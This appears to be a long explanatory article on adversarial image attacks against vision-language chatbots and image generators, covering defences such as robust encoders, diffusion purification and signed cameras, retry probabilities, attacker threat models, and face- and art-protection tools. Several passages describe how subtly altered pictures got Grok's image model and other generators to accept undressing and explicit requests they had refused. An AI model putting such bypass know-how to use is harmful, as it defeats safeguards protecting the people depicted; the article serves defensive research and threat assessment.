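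*Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet causes large drops in performance on unaltered pictures, and instead trained CLIP adversarially from the start. It reports much better robustness with CLIP's general abilities preserved. But *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes training from scratch as computationally intensive, which is why many groups prefer fine-tuning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) did not harden the largest public CLIP image encoders because it lacked the computing power. It hardened image and text encoders separately, and did not test attacks that alter the picture and the text together.

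Results from 2026 differ on how serious the trade-off still is. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) introduces R-Adapt, a method that reportedly beats standard fine-tuning on robustness with far less data and little loss of performance on ordinary pictures, including in LLaVA. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust CLIP models on unusual but natural pictures and found they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Both can be right if the loss appears mainly on pictures unlike those in the usual tests. Chatbot users send all sorts of pictures, so the second result is a good reason for caution.

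A hardened encoder can help even if it doesn't stop every attack, by forcing attackers to make changes that most people can see. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network. None of these results shows how well a closed commercial model with a hardened encoder would resist O-Attack.

Certified defences prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guarantee typically excludes some changes that are too small for people to notice, and the repeated runs require a lot of computation.

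### Cleaning the picture before the model reads it

Purification tries to remove the alteration from the picture and leaves the encoder unchanged. DiffPure and its successors use a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. They add enough noise to mask the alteration, then run the generator to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, and too much destroys details the user may be asking about. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual method also damages normal pixels because it adds the same amount of noise everywhere, so they vary the amount across the picture.

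*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the alteration into a weaker one. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, where the success rate of targeted attacks fell sharply after DiffPure but many descriptions were still wrong.

Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested purification against attacks that were not designed to overcome it, so their results show the defence at its best. Adaptive attackers take the purifier into account when they compute the perturbation. For simple filters and JPEG compression, they can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing, because its output is close to its input. This works much less well on diffusion purifiers, which considerably change even images that have not been attacked.

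Attackers can instead compute gradients through the whole purification process and average them over many random runs. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier tests of DiffPure did not do this thoroughly enough and so overestimated its robustness. In one of its experiments with diffusion purification, accuracy was 90.5% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the stronger attack. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) also describes diffusion purifiers as requiring a lot of computation and often weak against adaptive attacks.

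Adapting an attack to a purifier can also take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that beating a weak purifier with only nine diffusion steps took two data-centre graphics cards two days, and that another approach took about 2,000 GPU hours. It also found that the purifier's output varied visibly from run to run, which makes attacks harder but may sometimes cause the model to misread an ordinary picture.

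Attackers have generally beaten published defences. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that broke seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018, and another that broke all thirteen it examined from the following two years. In those studies the attacker mostly had full knowledge of the defence, which outsiders don't have with a commercial product. But outsiders can retry, and if a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 variants has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

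### Protecting the system around the model

Zhang and colleagues expect models to stay vulnerable for the near future, but think the systems built around them can be made safer. They suggest that models explain their reasoning, since a long answer can reveal the attack, as it did with the Tylenol box. This would work best if the platform always showed an explanation, whatever the prompt asked for, but it would still depend on an attentive reader.

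They also suggest that platforms limit the reach of AI answers about images, label them as possibly manipulated, or spread corrections once someone finds an error. Platforms could do this without detecting the alteration in advance. But some readers will already have believed the answer before a correction appears, and labelling every answer would also cast doubt on the correct ones.

Signed camera images could address the problem more directly. The camera computes a short code from the picture and signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is exactly what the camera recorded. The check fails if an attacker changes even one colour value, including when people cannot see the change.

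Harmless edits such as cropping and compression also break a simple signature. Zhang and colleagues point to cryptographic systems designed to prove that an edited picture differs from the signed original only in permitted ways, but they still call image signing a hypothetical solution. It can't help with pictures taken without a signing camera, such as the Moon landing photograph, and a screenshot loses the signature. As long as most legitimate pictures have no signature, a platform can't treat a missing one as evidence of an attack. A valid signature also shows only where a file came from. Someone could display an altered picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera to get a genuine signature, though the alteration would have to survive being photographed.

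## Evidence from outside the laboratory: how much the limits protect

Most of the success rates in these experiments are for a single attempt with each picture. A real attacker can test a picture through a developer account or a private social media account and publish it only if it works. A low average success rate can therefore understate the risk, but how much retries help depends on why attempts fail.

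### What repeated attempts can achieve

Gemini 3.1 Pro named the target in 20 of the 90 altered portraits, or 22.2%. Suppose an attacker makes five pictures, each with an independent 22.2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.222)⁵ ≈ 0.72

The same average would also result if 20 of the 90 source-target pairs worked every time and the other 70 never did. An attacker who had to use one particular pair would then have a 22% chance of success after one attempt and the same chance after fifty.

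The truth may lie in between. If pᵢ is the chance that one attempt works for pair i, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is the average over all pairs of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The table compares three assumptions, all of which give an average of 22.2% for one attempt:

| Assumption | Pairs out of 90 where two new pictures both work | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a 22.2% chance | 4 | 72% |
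| Half the pairs have a 40% chance, half 4.4% | 7 | 56% |
| Each pair always works or never does | 20 | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues made only one altered picture per pair, so their results can't show which of these assumptions is right. Based on the middle column, a small test could make two new pictures for every pair, with fresh random crops, and count the pairs for which both work. A larger study would also use several photographs of each person and repeat every question, to separate the effect of the photograph from chance variation in the alteration and in the model's answers.

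The easiest way to retry is to ask about the same file again, but this often produces the same answer. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk as the subject of the arrest article in all five attempts. The wrong verdicts on Roaccutane were just as consistent. Claude's answers about the historical photographs, however, varied.

Switching to another pair helps an attacker much more. If 20 of the 90 pairs always work and the rest never do, an attacker who tries five different pairs at random has about a 72% chance of finding one that works. The real figure might be lower if the five pairs share a target who is hard to imitate, or higher if the attacker first ranks the pictures on a separate public model.

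Platforms can make retries harder. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including repeated probing. The detector's verdict is also delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. A chatbot gives an attacker much more feedback, because it describes what it sees within seconds of each upload. The attacker's main uncertainty is whether the public version of the model will behave like the one used for testing.

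### Attackers with fewer choices

Someone who only wants to embarrass a chatbot can use any source, target and question, and discard the attempts that fail. Most harmful aims allow less choice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish attackers who can choose the starting picture from those who must work with a given one. They note that spam researchers had long made a similar distinction between spammers who want any message to get through a filter and those who need a particular message to get through.

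Applied to attacks on chatbots, the distinction looks like this:

| Aim | Fixed, or outside the attacker's control | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a chatbot confuses celebrities | Nothing | Both people, their photographs and the question |
| Have a poisonous mushroom declared edible | The species shown, and usually the question | The photograph and the edible species |
| Get an image generator to depict a protected public figure | The person shown | The photograph, the target face and the request |
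| Have a famous news photograph called fake | The photograph, and often the question | The target |
| Link one named person to a crime when strangers ask | The target person and the question | The picture of the crime |

The last attacker has the hardest task, because the model must name one particular person. This is much harder than making it fail to identify the person actually shown, and the model must both recognise the chosen person and not refuse to name them. The attacker can try many photographs of arrests but can't stop a stranger from asking what the article says, and the attack on the news article failed when the model was asked that question.

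Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of strangers' questions produce the wrong name. If five strangers ask, the chance that all five get the wrong name is 8% (0.6⁵), so a public thread will usually contain contradictory answers. But the chance that at least one of them gets the wrong name is 99%. An attacker who needs a single damaging screenshot is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who needs consistent answers.

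### Simpler ways to deceive

The general objection to this line of research is that people with harmful aims have easier methods. For example, an attacker who only needs a screenshot could forge one in an ordinary image editor.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. In their stop sign example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign could compute a subtle alteration, but this takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's model. Knocking the sign over needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. In the realistic cases they describe, attackers make large, obvious changes. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match get past copyright filters by cropping the video or filming a television screen, and their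 viewers accept these changes.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of those pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades, but no evidence that anyone had used gradients to compute an alteration.

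They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time the attacker spends.

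The phishing evidence from 2022 is an imperfect guide to attacks on chatbots in 2026, because attackers had no public model similar to the phishing detector on which they could easily practise. Public CLIP models, by contrast, are good substitutes for the encoders in many chatbots. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, criticises research for assuming that attackers have information they often lack in practice. This criticism applies less here, because matching embeddings requires no inside knowledge of the model under attack. A consumer graphics card is also enough for the computation.

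Still, ordinary fakes attract many reactions without needing a chatbot to misread anything. In *Revealed*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact counted more than 380,000 reactions to just over 100 Facebook posts with invented stories about politicians. Most used AI-generated pictures, and one, of Nigel Farage with a rescued dog, drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated content now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

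The easiest method can change when a platform blocks it. In late 2025, users got Grok to produce millions of sexualised deepfakes, mostly of women, just by asking. X then tightened its rules for edits of women's pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested what a determined user could do next, using pictures of AI-generated people. Grok's image model rejected every request to undress a woman in an unaltered picture, but accepted 81 of 100 after the researchers altered the pictures to match men. People already wanted these images and the easy route had closed, so the argument that attackers will use simpler methods is much less reassuring here.

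### Errors without an attack

Chatbots also make serious mistakes about pictures that nobody has altered to mislead them. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several models gave misinformation, sometimes even after the charity had written about the claim. The errors were about wars and royal fall-outs as well as AI-generated images, so they don't show how often chatbots get pictures wrong.

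A case from September 2026 shows what such an error looks like. After a White House dinner for Xi Jinping, a picture spread that appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger. It was an AI-edited version of a Getty photograph. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, describes asking four chatbots about it:

| Chatbot | Verdict on the edited picture |
|---|---|
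| Grok | Real |
| ChatGPT | Fake |
| Gemini | Fake, because the fork and spoon looked warped and fused |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not enough evidence |

Grok repeated its verdict when asked again and said there was no sign of manipulation, although the original photograph was widely available online.

Grok described the scene mostly accurately, recognising Musk, the cutlery and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, beside him. But it misjudged whether the picture was genuine. An adversarial image instead makes a model misread the content, so better robustness to altered pixels wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

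Such errors reduce the need for an attack, because someone can privately test ordinary fakes, without computing any perturbation, to find one that a chatbot confirms as real. If the chatbot wrongly confirms one ordinary fake in ten and the errors are independent, testing 20 fakes gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that it confirms (1 − 0.9²⁰).

This method gives an attacker little control, though. The attacker may find a fake that Grok will defend as authentic, but is unlikely to make Grok call a Tylenol box dangerous or prefer a $50 watch to a G-Shock. Zhang and colleagues also argue that ordinary errors have become much rarer, so users trust the models more and attackers can exploit that trust. The errors reported in August and September 2026 show that the models still need to improve a lot, at least at judging whether a picture is authentic.

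### What a near-invisible change adds

Zhang and colleagues accept that simpler methods often achieved the same ends in the past. But they argue that the small size of the change matters with chatbots, because users have no sign that the model is responding to a different picture from the one they see.

Ordinary fakes do leave such signs. In the dinner picture, the face of Apple's Tim Cook was visibly warped. The Straits Times' *Missing glove in Truth Social post?* reports on an apparently AI-edited photograph that Donald Trump posted the same week. He wore one glove and a plain tie in it, but agency photographs showed two gloves and a striped tie. Forensic software also found traces of generative AI.

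The same checks are less useful against an adversarial version of a genuine photograph. Anyone who compares the altered Moon landing picture with NASA's original will find the same astronaut, flag and shadows. The false statement is in the chatbot's answer, so examining the picture alone won't reveal it.

How much this helps the attacker depends on what the reader knows. Only readers who can recognise a death cap will see from the picture that the answer is wrong. People who look for the change to the image can often see it as texture.

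Gilmer and colleagues had already acknowledged that a less noticeable change can give an attacker better deniability and more time before detection, but they doubted that an attack would ever depend on it. The commercial cases fit that description well. A dishonest seller could upload a stolen picture of a Rolex, but a buyer or an auditor would see the deception at once, whereas an altered photograph of the seller's own watch looks like a slightly noisy product picture.

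In other cases, it hardly matters whether the alteration is visible. Someone who wants an image generator to accept a forbidden picture may be the only person who sees the altered version, and will share only the output. Zhang and colleagues submitted 100 altered explicit pictures to three generators and requested a cartoon version. All three had refused the unaltered originals, but they accepted 70% to 100% of the altered pictures, depending on the generator and the type of target. A limit of 8/255 does not constrain a user with this goal, who can add as much visible noise as the generator will accept.

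### No documented malicious use

There is no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously using an image of this kind to make a deployed vision-language model misread a picture. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by any kind of adversarial example. That search predates today's chatbots, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still treated such attacks as hypothetical, writing about what platforms should do "if" they start to appear.

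*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from the case studies in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE. It points out that some of these attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Academics also ran the tests on Grok, ChatGPT and the other chatbots, but they explained more clearly who might benefit from such attacks.

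The lack of documented cases is reasonable evidence that such attacks aren't yet common, but poor evidence that they never happen. A user who gets a wrong answer about a picture will probably blame an ordinary chatbot error, and so will a fact-checker. Proving otherwise would require the file the attacker uploaded, and preferably the unaltered original, so that an investigator could subtract one from the other and look for the added pattern. Compression by the platform may have blurred that pattern, and an attacker's own photograph of a mushroom has no public original. Apruzzese and colleagues call for more research on the forensics of adversarial examples and concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

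At least one company, Grok's maker xAI, has had a specific warning. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings through its public security channel on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no response. They then published, arguing that the weakness probably exists regardless of their work and that openness encourages defences. O-Attack and M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against newer versions of Grok in most cases, so there is no sign that xAI has fixed the problem.

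### Tools that protect faces and artwork

People use alterations of this kind outside the laboratory to protect their own pictures. Fawkes, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, slightly changes photographs of a person so that the embeddings of those photographs move towards those of someone else. If a company collects the changed photographs to train a face recogniser, the recogniser learns the wrong features for that person. It may then fail to identify them in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a street camera.

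Glaze, released by the same laboratory in 2023, does something similar for artists. It moves a painting's embedding towards that of a version in a different style, while the painting still looks like the original to people. An image generator trained on the altered paintings should then learn to imitate the wrong style. Both tools use much the same calculation as an attack on a chatbot, but they target models that learn from the pictures, whereas the chatbot attack only has to mislead a model while it processes one.

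Neither tool has given lasting protection. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested Fawkes in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) and found that a company could defeat it by keeping the photographs until a better recogniser became available. Without waiting, a company could also run the public tool on its own photographs and train a recogniser to resist the changes. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that simple processing with standard software, such as enlarging the pictures, greatly weakened Glaze and similar tools. Florian Tramèr worked on both studies and on the chatbot attacks with Zhang.

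Attacks on chatbots may be less fragile than these protective alterations, because the protector has a much harder task. Once a company has copied a photograph, the owner can't improve the alteration, which has to work against every recogniser the company tries later. If the alteration had an 80% chance of surviving each new generation of recognisers, independently of the others, its chance of surviving five would be 33% (0.8⁵). Someone copying an artist's style can also try several ways of cleaning the pictures and keep the best result. A chatbot's operator, by contrast, has to handle each upload within seconds, without spoiling the ordinary ones.

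The attacker's picture has to work only once, on the model in use that day. If an update corrects the error a week later, people will already have read the answer and may have acted on it. A dishonest seller is in a weaker position, because a product picture has to mislead shopping assistants for as long as the listing is online. The seller would have to retest the picture after every update, but could replace it when it stops working, which the owner of a copied photograph cannot do.
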